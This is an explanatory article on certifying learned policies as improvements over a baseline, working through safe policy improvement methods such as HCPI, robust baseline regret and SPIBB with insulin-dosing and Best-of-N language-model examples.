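# Certifying AI actions as improvements over a baseline policy

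## What it means to improve on a baseline policy

A baseline policy is the way a task is done now, such as a hospital's dosing protocol, a retailer's ordering rule, or the controller already running on a machine. Certifying an AI system against a baseline means showing, at a stated level of confidence, that the system does at least as well as existing practice, or at least as safely. Certification doesn't require showing that the system is the best possible. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions from the rewards that follow them.

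Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, point out that a hospital or investment manager does not usually run an untested policy without some assurance about how it compares with the one in use. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, likewise requires that a policy learned from hospital records be certified as an improvement on the status quo before deployment.

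### A dosing rule as a decision problem

Blood glucose often rises after heart surgery, even in people without diabetes, and intensive-care staff lower it with insulin. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which is associated with infections and kidney injury, while too much can make it dangerously low. Most hospitals have a sliding scale, a table that converts a glucose reading into an insulin dose. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents a learning system for insulin dosing, and most of the terms in this section describe parts of that system.

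The *state* is the information available at the time of a decision. Here it is an hourly record of more than 70 features, including recent glucose readings, laboratory values and whether the patient is on a ventilator. The *action* is the insulin dose for the hour, from 0 to 10 units. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A sliding scale is a very simple policy because the dose depends only on the glucose reading. Clinicians who use their judgement also follow a policy in this sense, though nobody has written it down. For the same patient, some would give two units and others four.

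Each hour then receives a *reward*. Desman and colleagues give +0.2 when glucose is between 140 and 180 mg/dL and less outside that band, down to −1 below 70 or at 220 and above. They also subtract a small penalty proportional to the square of the dose. The *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards in one run, in which each hour counts γ times as much as the hour before it, where γ is the discount factor. With their γ of 0.67, roughly the next three hours matter. An invented patient with readings of 150, 190 and 65 on doses of 2, 3 and 0 units would receive rewards of 0.196, −0.109 and −1, so the three-hour return would be 0.196 − 0.67 × 0.109 − 0.67² × 1, or about −0.33. A policy's *performance* is its expected return over all the patients and chance events it would meet.

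States, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, rewards and γ together make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" stands for the assumption that the current state holds everything in the past that bears on the future. (Modellers help the assumption along by packing some history into the state. Desman and colleagues include the previous four hours of glucose values.)

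A hospital cannot let an algorithm try out doses on patients. *Offline reinforcement learning* avoids such trials by learning from a fixed set of past interactions. The policy that produced the records is the *behaviour policy*, in this case the clinicians' dosing. The *baseline policy*, written π_b, is the fixed default against which the hospital judges a new policy. The two are often the same, but a hospital could learn from its clinicians' records and still judge the new policy against its printed sliding scale.

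*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes a typical weakness of learning from records. The learned policy may favour actions that rarely occur in the data, so their estimated values are extrapolations. Because the algorithm computes each state's value from the values of the states that follow, one bad estimate can spread to earlier states.

In 920 held-out patients, Desman and colleagues estimated a return of 0.0 for their insulin system, compared with −1.29 for the clinicians. In 649 patients from a separate database, the gap was much smaller, at −0.63 for the system and −1.02 for the clinicians. The second comparison is the better guide because the team had trained 200 models and chosen the one that scored best on the first group. In both groups, the clinicians' figure reflects what happened to patients, while the system's figure is an estimate of what would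 have happened if the system had been used.

### Optimal, improved and safe

Calling a new policy good could mean that it is *optimal*: no other policy performs better. The usual formal version is a little weaker. Steier's definition requires a learning algorithm to produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best. "Good" could also mean that the policy is *no worse than the baseline*, which leaves open how far both fall short of the best, or that it *never enters a forbidden state*, whatever its average performance. A policy can easily meet one of these standards and fail another, as four invented dosing policies show. Suppose that 0.1 is the highest performance any policy can reach, and that the forbidden state is a glucose level below 54 mg/dL.

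| Policy | Performance | Patients who drop below 54 mg/dL | Optimal? | No worse than the baseline? | Never enters the forbidden state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding scale (the baseline) | −1.0 | 2% | No | Yes | No |
| Tight control | 0.1 | 3% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Partial update | −0.6 | 4% | No | Yes | No |
| Minimal insulin | −1.4 | 0% | No | No | Yes |

Minimal insulin avoids every dangerous low by leaving patients' glucose high. The partial update does improve performance, but it also doubles the rate of the outcome that the hospital most wants to avoid. This can happen even though the reward penalises low glucose, because the reward of Desman and colleagues gives an hour at 65 mg/dL the same penalty as an hour at 35 or an hour at 230. A policy that prevents many hours of high glucose can therefore cause a few severe lows and still score higher than the baseline.

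A strictly optimal policy cannot be worse than the baseline, because it must perform at least as well as every available policy, including the baseline. This guarantee does not extend to nearly optimal policies. If the best possible performance is 0.1 and the baseline achieves 0.05, a new policy that achieves −0.05 is within 0.2 of the best but worse than the baseline.

A policy can improve on the baseline and still be unsafe outside made-up examples, too. *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* reports an unconstrained offline learner for sedation with an estimated return of 1.214, on a scale where imitating the clinicians scores 1.0. The learner violated hard constraints at a rate of 4.2%, but a hospital that required only a higher score would have accepted it.

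Much of the confusion comes from the word "safe". Petrik and colleagues call a policy safe if its true performance is no worse than the baseline's. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) instead uses the word for maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, call safety "an overloaded term", then adopt the comparative sense. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two senses. They write that safe policy improvement provides a performance guarantee but assumes that the baseline is safe. A guarantee about unsafe states requires a shield, a separate component that removes actions that violate a stated safety requirement.

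A claim about forbidden states must also cover future states. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that satisfy the constraints now from states where the policy will continue to satisfy them. For example, a patient with a blood glucose of 95 mg/dL and a large dose of insulin still taking effect is in an acceptable state but may later enter an unacceptable one.

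### The guarantee

*Safe policy improvement*, or SPI, is the standard name for finding a policy that meets the following condition. Write ρ(π) for the performance of a policy π in the real environment. Then the new policy π must satisfy

Pr( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy performs no worse than the baseline minus ζ. The *tolerance* ζ is the loss against the baseline that the guarantee permits, and the *error probability* δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If the sliding scale performs at −1.0, a hospital that sets ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 requires 95% confidence that the new policy performs at −1.1 or better. As Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge, "improvement" is a loose term here, because with a positive ζ the new policy may be slightly worse than the old one. The definition in Petrik and colleagues corresponds to ζ =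 0.

δ measures the risk that the data are misleading, for instance because the hospital happened to record an unusual run of cases. It is not a share of patients. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, stress that calling a policy safe in this sense expresses a belief about the policy given the data, not a property of the policy itself. The condition applies only to the average across patients, so a policy can meet it by a wide margin and still serve some patients worse than the sliding scale did.

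The condition also doesn't require any change, so an algorithm that always returns the baseline satisfies it every time but is useless. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) therefore reports two rates for a method that adopts a new policy only on high-confidence evidence that it beats the baseline. The first is how often the method returns a policy worse than the baseline. With δ at 0.05, this rate stayed at or below 5% in more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data. The second is how often the method returns a strictly better policy, and it is the only one of the two that shows whether such a cautious method still finds improvements.

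Medicine has long made similar claims, called noninferiority claims. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomly assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to insulin doses either recommended by an AI system or chosen by senior physicians. They set a margin of 6 percentage points of time in the target glucose range, or nearly an hour and a half a day. This margin corresponds to ζ, and their one-sided error rate of 0.025 corresponds to δ. Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in range, compared with 73.6% in the physicians' group. The estimated difference was 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The whole interval lies above −6, so the system met the standard for noninferiority, but it includes zero, so the trial did not show that the system was better. Physicians reviewed every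 recommendation and adopted 752 of 760, so the result applies to the system with physician review. The trial also treated patients under both policies, which offline learning does not do.

### Why a relative claim can need less evidence

To show that a dosing policy is optimal, one has to rule out every better policy, including policies that give doses no clinician has tried. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this difficulty for an offline learner using a coverage ratio, C*. This is the largest factor by which the optimal policy takes some action in some state more often than the behaviour policy, which produced the data. If the optimal policy would give eight units to a certain kind of patient in 10% of hours and clinicians did so in 0.1%, C* is at least 100, and the amount of data the standard guarantee requires grows in proportion to C*. If clinicians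 never did so, C* is infinite, and no algorithm can guarantee anything better than the behaviour policy. *A Tutorial* (2025) concludes that when the data cover a single policy, the goal has to change from approximating the optimal policy to matching the behaviour policy.

That more modest goal is achievable because, as Petrik and colleagues note, the data in practice often come from running the baseline, so its consequences are the best-estimated part of the problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) works through a case with one state, which shows most clearly how much this helps. Say that for one type of patient the baseline dose is two units, with 1,000 records and a confidence interval for its mean reward from 0.08 to 0.12. Six units has four records, a higher observed mean of 0.18, and an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. A learner that compares observed means picks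 six units based on only four records, while a pessimistic learner compares the lower ends of the intervals and stays with two units.

If the intervals are correct, the true mean of the dose chosen by the pessimistic rule is at least that dose's lower bound. This bound is at least as high as the baseline dose's, because the rule picks the dose with the highest lower bound. The loss against the baseline therefore cannot exceed the gap between the baseline dose's true mean and its lower bound, which is at most 0.04 here. Uncertainty about the other doses, including six units, does not affect this limit. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* extends the argument to full MDPs, under assumptions about how well the learner's function class can represent the values of policies. The learner can again compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if they do not cover the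 optimal one.

Less evidence is also needed when the two policies overlap. If the new policy copies the sliding scale everywhere except for one group of patients, only the change for that group needs evidence. Laroche and colleagues' method therefore copies the baseline's probabilities wherever data are scarce. Uncertainty that affects both policies can also cancel out. Suppose the baseline's performance could be anywhere between −1.2 and −0.8 given the records, and the new policy is better by 0.1 in every model of the patients that fits them. A test that compares the new policy's worst case, −1.1, with the baseline's best case, −0.8, will reject the new policy even though it is better in every model. Petrik and colleagues observe that even the baseline may fail this kind of test when compared with itself. They instead compare both policies within the same model, which in this example gives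 a difference of 0.1 every time.

The relative claim is still hard to certify. A tight guarantee needs a number of records per state and action that Galesloot and colleagues describe as prohibitively large. If nobody has yet run the default, there are no records of how it performs. Thomas and colleagues add that any such guarantee assumes that the future resembles the past, so a hospital that changes its surgical practice weakens the certificate even if the policy stays the same. However, a poor baseline is easy to improve on, and Desman and colleagues warn that sliding scales, which ignore everything about the patient except the glucose reading, can be ineffective and dangerous.

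### Three roles for the default

SPI uses the default's performance as a benchmark and applies statistical tests to logged data to decide whether a candidate performs better. The default can also be a fallback controller, as when an insulin pump returns to the hospital's protocol because a proposed dose cannot be shown to be safe. Impact measures use the default to define a state of the world for comparison. They penalise a system for making the world differ from what it would have been under a default such as doing nothing.

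One policy can fill more than one role. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a trusted policy to set how far an untested policy may depart from the trusted one, at a risk level the user chooses.

Methods that compare outcomes with a reference state of the world normally penalise deviations from it rather than certify that an action is an improvement. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a general form in which the system receives its task reward minus λ times the deviation from the reference state, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the task reward is 10 and the penalty for damage done along the way is 4, a system that maximises the total will do the damage. The default may also be a poor standard. Lindner and colleagues note that, for a system driving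 a car on a highway, doing nothing probably ends in a crash.

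## Testing a candidate policy against the baseline with logged data

A hospital with a new dosing policy and several years of records may want to know whether the records justify replacing the sliding scale. The best-known procedure for this decision is High-Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI), which Thomas and colleagues published in 2015. Most later tests keep its outline and change one or two parts.

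### Accept the candidate or keep the baseline

HCPI needs a set of trajectories, an error probability δ and a required performance ρ₋. A trajectory is the full record of one run, such as the hourly states, doses and rewards of one patient. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set ρ₋ to the estimated performance of the policy already in use. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
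2. Search the training set for a single candidate policy.
3. From the test set, compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. The true performance is at least this high with probability 1 − δ or more.
4. If the bound reaches ρ₋, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the hospital keeps its baseline.

Suppose the sliding scale's performance is −1.0. A candidate with an estimated performance of −0.7 and a lower bound of −0.9 passes. Another with a better estimate of −0.5 but a lower bound of −1.3 fails, because the records don't give enough confidence that it is at least as good as the sliding scale.

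The split matters because a search through many policies tends to pick one that looks good in the data partly by chance. If the hospital then tests that policy on the same data, the same chance inflates the test result. Thomas and colleagues show that even a search that considers only two policies and tests both on all the data can wrongly pass one of them with probability up to 2δ, and real searches consider far more. In HCPI, the test set doesn't influence which candidate is tested, so a single test at level δ is enough.

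Any learning algorithm could propose the candidate, but Thomas and colleagues use a search that takes the test into account. For each policy it considers, the search predicts the lower bound that a test set of the given size would produce. It picks the policy with the highest estimated performance among those predicted to pass, or the one with the highest predicted bound if none are. With few trajectories, this search overfits and finds candidates that look excellent on the training set but fail the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore search only among mixtures of the baseline and another policy, and they choose the mixing weight by cross-validation on the training set. With a weight of 0.5, an action that the baseline takes with probability 0.4 must keep a probability between 0.2 and 0.7.

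### Importance weighting

Step 3 requires estimating how a candidate policy would perform before anyone has run it. Thomas and colleagues use importance weighting, which gives a logged trajectory more weight if the candidate would have been more likely to produce it than the policy that did.

Take the case where the baseline π_b produced the records. The probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π is the probability of the first state, multiplied at each step by the probability π(a|s) of the action and the probability of the next state. Under π_b the same product has π_b(a|s) in place of π(a|s). In the ratio of the two, the first state and all the transition probabilities cancel, which is fortunate because nobody knows them. This leaves the importance weight

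w(τ) = ∏ π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ).

Now write R(τ) for the return and p(τ) and p_b(τ) for the trajectory's probability under each policy. The average of w(τ)R(τ) over the baseline's trajectories is

Σ p_b(τ) · [p(τ)/p_b(τ)] · R(τ) = Σ p(τ)R(τ) = ρ(π).

So the weighted returns have the right average, even though every one of them comes from a patient treated under the old policy.

The derivation needs π_b to give a nonzero probability to every action the candidate might take. If nurses follow a printed sliding scale exactly, each reading leads to one dose, and the records contain no other doses for that reading. The derivation also needs the values of π_b(a|s). Software that randomises its choices can log these probabilities, but a hospital has to estimate them for its clinicians, and the estimates will be wrong if clinicians reacted to something the records omit, such as how ill a patient looked.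 *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) assumes that treatment depended only on recorded features, and notes that randomised experiments satisfy this assumption trivially but observational data generally do not.

Even when both conditions hold, importance weighting becomes unreliable over long horizons. Suppose that each hour the baseline chooses between two doses with equal probability, and that the candidate always gives the higher dose. After one hour, half the trajectories match the candidate, and each has a weight of 2. After ten hours, only 1 trajectory in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matches, with a weight of 1,024, and the rest have a weight of zero. A hospital with 1,000 trajectories has a 38% chance of having no match, in which case the estimate is zero however good the candidate is. If it has exactly one match, the estimate depends on a single patient's return. Even if every matching patient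 had a return of 1, the hospital would need about 102,000 trajectories to reduce the standard error to 0.1. Over a full day of hourly doses, only 1 trajectory in 16.8 million matches.

The weights stay manageable if the candidate changes little. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Liu and Xiong, 2026) applies this to training an orchestrator, the component that decides which language model or tool to call next and which earlier outputs to pass on. Each update keeps the ratio π/π_old for every decision between 1 − η and 1 + η. With η = 0.1, the weight of a ten-decision trajectory cannot exceed 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. This limit slows progress, since an action that the old policy takes half the time can rise to at most 52.5% in one update.

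Liu and Xiong then collect fresh trajectories under the old policy and switch to the candidate policy only if a lower bound on the gain is above zero. On controlled tasks, where they could check the true gain, their method never accepted a harmful update. Fresh trajectories are easy to collect for software that can rerun its tasks, but much harder to collect in a hospital.

### From weighted returns to a lower bound

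Thomas and colleagues compare three ways of computing the bound. Only one of them holds exactly for a fixed number of trajectories. It is a concentration inequality from a companion paper by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. Scale all returns to lie between 0 and 1, and cap each weighted return at some value c. If X̄ and s² are the mean and variance of the n capped values, the bound is

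X̄ − √(2 s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Capping can only lower the mean, so the bound remains valid for any c fixed in advance. The algorithm chooses c using a twentieth of the data and computes the bound on the rest. But no choice of c makes the bound useful in the ten-hour example. With n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and c = 1,024, the last term alone is 8.8, although no policy can perform above 1. With c = 10, the last term falls to 0.09, but the capped mean is only about 0.01 on average, because the one matching patient counts for 10 instead of 1,024.

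The other two bounds come from a t-test, which assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed, and a bootstrap, which resamples the data 2,000 times to estimate how much the average varies. Both guarantees are asymptotic, meaning that the error rate approaches δ as the number of trajectories grows but may be higher with any given number. Thomas and colleagues call the resulting algorithms "semi-safe".

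One experiment tested the effect of the assumptions by computing 95% lower bounds on the mean of a distribution with a heavy upper tail, similar to that of importance-weighted returns. In 100,000 trials, the concentration inequality never produced a bound above the true mean, which is far more cautious than a 95% bound requires. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5%, while the t-test's started lower and approached 5% as the sample size grew. The t-test was too cautious because small samples usually miss the rare, very large values, which makes the average too low. This pattern isn't guaranteed and can reverse when the rare large values are negative.

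The same ordering appeared on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Certifying an improvement with the concentration inequality took 900 trajectories, or 400 when cross-validation limited how far the candidate moved from the baseline. The bootstrap needed as few as 50 across the test problems. On Mountain Car, fewer than 0.6% of the tests wrongly passed a policy, and the allowed rate was 5%. Thomas and colleagues saw no errors on a small grid problem or on a simulation of online advertising built from company data, but the advertising simulation had only ten trials, too few to confirm that the error rate is within 5%.

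### Comparing both policies under the same dynamics

HCPI compares the candidate with a number, ρ₋, that it treats as known. Cho and colleagues point out that the baseline's performance is usually an estimate too, and that HCPI ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. The obvious fix can reject even the baseline, as Petrik and colleagues observed, because it requires a candidate's worst case to match or beat the baseline's best case.

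Let ξ stand for one possible set of transition probabilities, and Ξ for all those that fit the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, Ξ contains the true one. The strict test requires

min ρ(π, ξ) ≥ max ρ(π_b, ξ),

where each side may use a different ξ from Ξ, although both policies would run in the same world. In one of Petrik and colleagues' examples, the optimal policy returns 11 or −9 depending on the unknown dynamics, and the baseline returns 10 or −10. The optimal policy is better by 1 either way, but the strict test compares −9 with +10 and rejects it.

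Petrik and colleagues instead look for the policy that maximises

min [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_b, ξ)],

with the same ξ in both terms. They call this minimising robust baseline regret. The baseline itself scores exactly zero, so the best policy scores zero or more. Whenever Ξ contains the true dynamics, that policy is at least as good as the baseline. The guarantee holds for a finite number of records, provided that the bounds used to build Ξ do.

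In their Example 4, a policy chooses between two actions in the first state, and there are two possible sets of dynamics. The baseline takes the first action and later makes a mistake that any improved policy would correct.

| Choice in the first state | Return under dynamics 1 | Return under dynamics 2 | Gain under dynamics 1 | Gain under dynamics 2 | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
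| First action, mistake corrected | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second action | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each action half the time | 2.5 | 1.5 | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Neither action alone guarantees a gain, because each merely equals the baseline under one of the two dynamics. A policy that takes the first action with probability p gains p under dynamics 1 and 1 − p under dynamics 2. The smaller of these is largest at p = ½, where the guaranteed gain is ½. An ordinary MDP with known dynamics always has an optimal deterministic policy, so searching only deterministic policies loses nothing, but here that search would find no guaranteed gain. The mixture would also fail the strict test, since its worst return of 1.5 is below the baseline's best return of 2.

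The drawback is that finding the best policy by this criterion is NP-hard, as Petrik and colleagues prove, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem unless P = NP. Even computing the guaranteed gain of one given policy is NP-hard. An algorithm can find the worst dynamics for a single policy by working backwards from state to state, but the gain depends on both the candidate and the baseline. A transition that hurts the candidate may hurt the baseline even more, so the worst choice of transitions in one state depends on the choices in all the others.

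The difficulty disappears if the consequences of the baseline's actions are known exactly, because the baseline's return is then a constant. The remaining task is a standard robust planning problem, which polynomial-time algorithms can solve. Petrik and colleagues' practical algorithm therefore sets the model's error to zero for the baseline's actions. This approximation is reasonable when the baseline produced most of the data, but the guarantee now depends on the approximation.

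The algorithm was tested on a simulated grid of customer interactions. The data came from a policy that acted at random, so it didn't favor the baseline's actions. Over 40 runs, the algorithm improved on the baseline much more than the strict test did when there were few samples. Planning with the estimated model as if it were true sometimes gave policies far worse than the baseline.

Tests based on importance weighting can use the same cancellation without a model of the dynamics. They can estimate the gain directly by averaging (w(τ) − 1)R(τ) over the baseline's trajectories, instead of estimating two performances and subtracting. If the candidate equals the baseline, every weight is 1 and the estimated gain is zero with no uncertainty. Cho and colleagues apply the idea to threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score reaches a cutoff. If a clinic considers lowering its cutoff from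 60 to 50, people who score above 60 or below 50 get the same treatment either way, so they contribute zero to the difference and only those in between add noise.

### Testing many candidates

If the hospital tests only one candidate, it may choose the wrong one because the training set is small, and then keep the baseline although a better policy was available. Testing several candidates makes it more likely that the hospital will find an improvement, but also that it will accept a policy that only looks better by chance.

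Suppose a hospital tests 20 candidates, none of them better than the baseline, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Yet the hospital would report 95% confidence in a policy that passed.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. Each of the 20 tests then allows a 0.25% chance of error. The chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the individual chances, so the overall error stays at or below 5% whether or not the tests are independent. With a bound based on the normal distribution, the margin below the estimate grows from 1.64 to 2.81 standard errors. The hospital would need about 2.9 times as much data to restore the original margin.

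Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when candidates resemble each other. The policies with cutoffs at 50 and 51 treat almost everyone alike, so chance affects their results in nearly the same way, and testing both is almost the same as running one test. Cho and colleagues estimate how strongly the candidates' results are correlated and use this to compute simultaneous lower bounds, which all hold at once with the chosen confidence. On synthetic data and on data from a French job-counselling programme, they report finding real improvements more often than earlier methods, especially when the data were noisy and the permitted error small. They deliberately chose a guarantee that is only asymptotic, because finite-sample bounds reject so many good policies.

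The same arithmetic applies when a system runs repeated tests as new data arrive. The HCPI paper gave the chance of any false pass over k rounds as 2δ, which Thomas (2017) corrected to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. Liu and Xiong keep the total below δ by allowing an error probability of δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second and so on.

### Abstaining where good policies disagree

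A candidate policy that overrides the baseline in every case needs evidence to support all of those changes. *Policy Learning with Abstention* describes a way to build candidates that override the baseline only where the evidence is fairly clear. The setting is a single decision per person about whether to treat them.

The learner first uses half of the training data to find the policy with the highest estimated value. It then collects all the policies whose estimated values are statistically indistinguishable from the highest. If two of these near-best policies recommend different treatments for a group of patients, there isn't enough evidence to determine how to treat that group. For each near-best policy, the learner therefore creates a version that abstains wherever the policy differs from the top one. It then uses the other half of the training data to choose the version with the highest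 estimated value, counting each abstention as the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus p.

The method turns the result into a candidate by replacing each abstention with the baseline's decision. Other methods follow the baseline in individual states where records are scarce. A larger bonus p produces more abstentions, which keeps the candidate closer to the baseline, so there is less to gain but the gain can be estimated more precisely. The best p is hard to know in advance, so the method tries five values from 0 to 0.2 and tests the resulting candidates on separate data, starting with the one from the smallest bonus. Bonferroni's correction splits δ = 5% evenly across the five tests, so each runs at 1%. The first candidate whose lower bound on the gain is above zero replaces the baseline.

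The paper proves a finite-sample result about how close the abstaining policy comes to the best policy, with each abstention credited at the bonus rate. The safety test's protection against adopting a worse policy is only asymptotic, because the test uses a normal approximation. Simulations with 200 to 5,000 records provide the evidence that the rate of harmful adoptions stays within 5% at realistic sample sizes.

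The simulations also compared the abstention method with two versions of HCPI and with a simpler rule that tests only the policy with the highest estimated value. With 500 records or fewer, the simpler rule did better, probably because the abstention method splits the data and divides δ by five, which makes improvements harder to certify in small samples. With 1,000 records or more, the abstention method found improvements most often and gained the most from them. Real records would be a harder test, because the synthetic data had known treatment probabilities and a treatment effect that depended in a simple way on two of five features.

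### When to sample more than one answer from a language model

The baseline can also be a language model that answers each prompt once. A common way to improve on it is Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers, scores them with a second model called a reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. If the scores are imperfect, a large N leads to selecting answers that the reward model overrates, and quality falls while the scores keep rising. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a rule that raises N above 1 only when logged data show an improvement.

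Importance weighting normally uses the probability of the logged answer, but companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal it. Schweisthal and colleagues use the answer's rank instead. Suppose that a share F of the model's answers to a prompt score lower than the logged answer. The logged answer outscores N − 1 others with probability Fᴺ⁻¹, and it could be any of the N draws. Leaving ties aside, Best-of-N returns it N·Fᴺ⁻¹ times as often as a single draw would. F can be estimated by drawing more answers and comparing their scores with that of the logged answer.

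The weights again become extreme, this time after a single decision. At N = 256, an answer that beats 99% of the others has a weight of about 20, one near the very top has a weight close to 256, and a middling answer has a weight near zero. In the experiments, 3,973 logged prompts carried about as much information at N = 256 as 25 equally weighted ones.

Schweisthal and colleagues use these weights to estimate the gain in two ways. The first averages the weighted rewards. The second, called doubly robust, predicts the reward with a model and uses the weighted data to correct the prediction errors, which usually gives narrower intervals. The rule then computes simultaneous lower bounds on the gain for N = 2, 4, 8, ..., 256, using a bootstrap that accounts for all eight candidates sharing the same data. It picks the N with the highest bound if that bound is positive, and otherwise stays with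 one answer.

The main tests used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The true reward was whether the final answer was correct, so unlike the reward model's scores, it could not be wrong. For each prompt, the log recorded whether one answer was correct. The researchers chose N 100 times, using different logged answers each time, and tested each choice on separate problems. The table shows two of their six pairings of a language model with a reward model. In the first pairing a single answer is best, and in the second more answers help a great deal.

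| Rule for choosing N | Qwen3.5-4B with OASST: change in accuracy (points) | Qwen3.5-4B with OASST: runs that ended worse than one answer | Gemma-2-2B with Skywork: change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 256 | −1.50 | 100% | +23.71 |
| Highest estimate, weighted | −0.84 | 77% | +21.86 |
| Highest estimate, doubly robust | −0.82 | 73% | +22.91 |
| Lower bound above zero, weighted | 0.00 | 1% | +16.17 |
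| Lower bound above zero, doubly robust | −0.19 | 14% | +20.57 |

Requiring a positive lower bound prevented most of the harmful choices, but their rate was still 14%, well above the nominal 5%. With 100 repetitions, the standard error is only about 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The theorem behind the rule is asymptotic, so its guarantee may not hold for an effective sample of 25. At N = 256, the doubly robust method's 95% intervals for this pairing contained the true value only 85% of the time. When the researchers also allowed N = 512, the rate of harmful choices rose to 33%.

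The simple weighted estimate stayed within its 5% error limit, probably for the same reason that the t-test was cautious in Thomas and colleagues' simulation. Correct answers count as 1 and wrong ones as 0, so a sample that misses the rare, heavily weighted answers makes Best-of-N look worse than it is. The doubly robust estimate starts from predictions, which were too optimistic for this pairing, and it stays too high if the sample misses the rare, heavily weighted corrections.

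In another setting, the weighted estimate's caution meant losing most of the accuracy gain. With Qwen3.5-4B and the more accurate Skywork reward model, using 256 answers raised accuracy by 3.11 points. The rule kept 2.23 points of this gain with the doubly robust estimate, but only 0.38 with the weighted one.

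## Copying the baseline where data are scarce

HCPI accepts or rejects a candidate policy as a whole, so a few badly chosen doses can sink a candidate that treats most patients better than the sliding scale does. SPI with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche and colleagues published in 2019, makes a separate decision about each action in each state. If the records contain enough cases of that action in that state, the learner may change its probability. Otherwise the learner copies the baseline. ("Bootstrapping" here means relying on the baseline. It has nothing to do with the bootstrap that resamples data to compute a confidence bound.)

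### The algorithm

SPIBB needs the records, the baseline's probabilities and a count threshold N∧. It has five steps:

1. Count how often each action occurs in each state. From the same records, build an estimated model of the environment, with observed frequencies as transition probabilities and average rewards as rewards.
2. Mark an action as uncertain in a state if its count there is at or below N∧. (Laroche and colleagues mark only counts below N∧, a difference of one record.)
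3. Take the baseline as the current policy. Use the model to estimate the value of each action, which is the expected return from taking it once and following the current policy afterwards.
4. In each state, keep the baseline's probability for every uncertain action. Give all the remaining probability to the well-tested action with the highest estimated value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the new policy until it stops changing.

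The procedure repeats because a better dose at three o'clock can change which dose is best at two. Laroche and colleagues prove that it converges to the policy that performs best in the estimated model among policies that copy the baseline for uncertain actions. The procedure has no test set and no final step that accepts or rejects the policy, so its only protection is the limits on what the learner may change.

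The table shows the calculation for one state. The probabilities and values come from an example by Laroche and colleagues, and the counts are invented. N∧ is 10, so actions 1 and 4 are uncertain.

| Action | Records | Estimated value | Baseline | Strict SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
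| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Estimated value of the policy | | | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

Strict SPIBB, which follows the five steps exactly, moves a probability of 0.4 from action 2 to action 3 and gains 0.4 × (3 − 2) = 0.4. This gain doesn't depend on the true values of actions 1 and 4, because the baseline and the new policy take them equally often. The greedy policy has a higher estimated value, but that estimate is based on four records. If action 4 is really worth 2, the greedy policy gets 2.0, less than the baseline's 2.2, while strict SPIBB gets 2.6.

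Relaxed SPIBB can lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. It did better than the strict version in most of Laroche and colleagues' experiments. However, it has no safety guarantee, because lowering a probability also relies on a poor estimate of the action's value. If action 1 is really worth 8, the baseline gets 3.3 and relaxed SPIBB gets 3.2.

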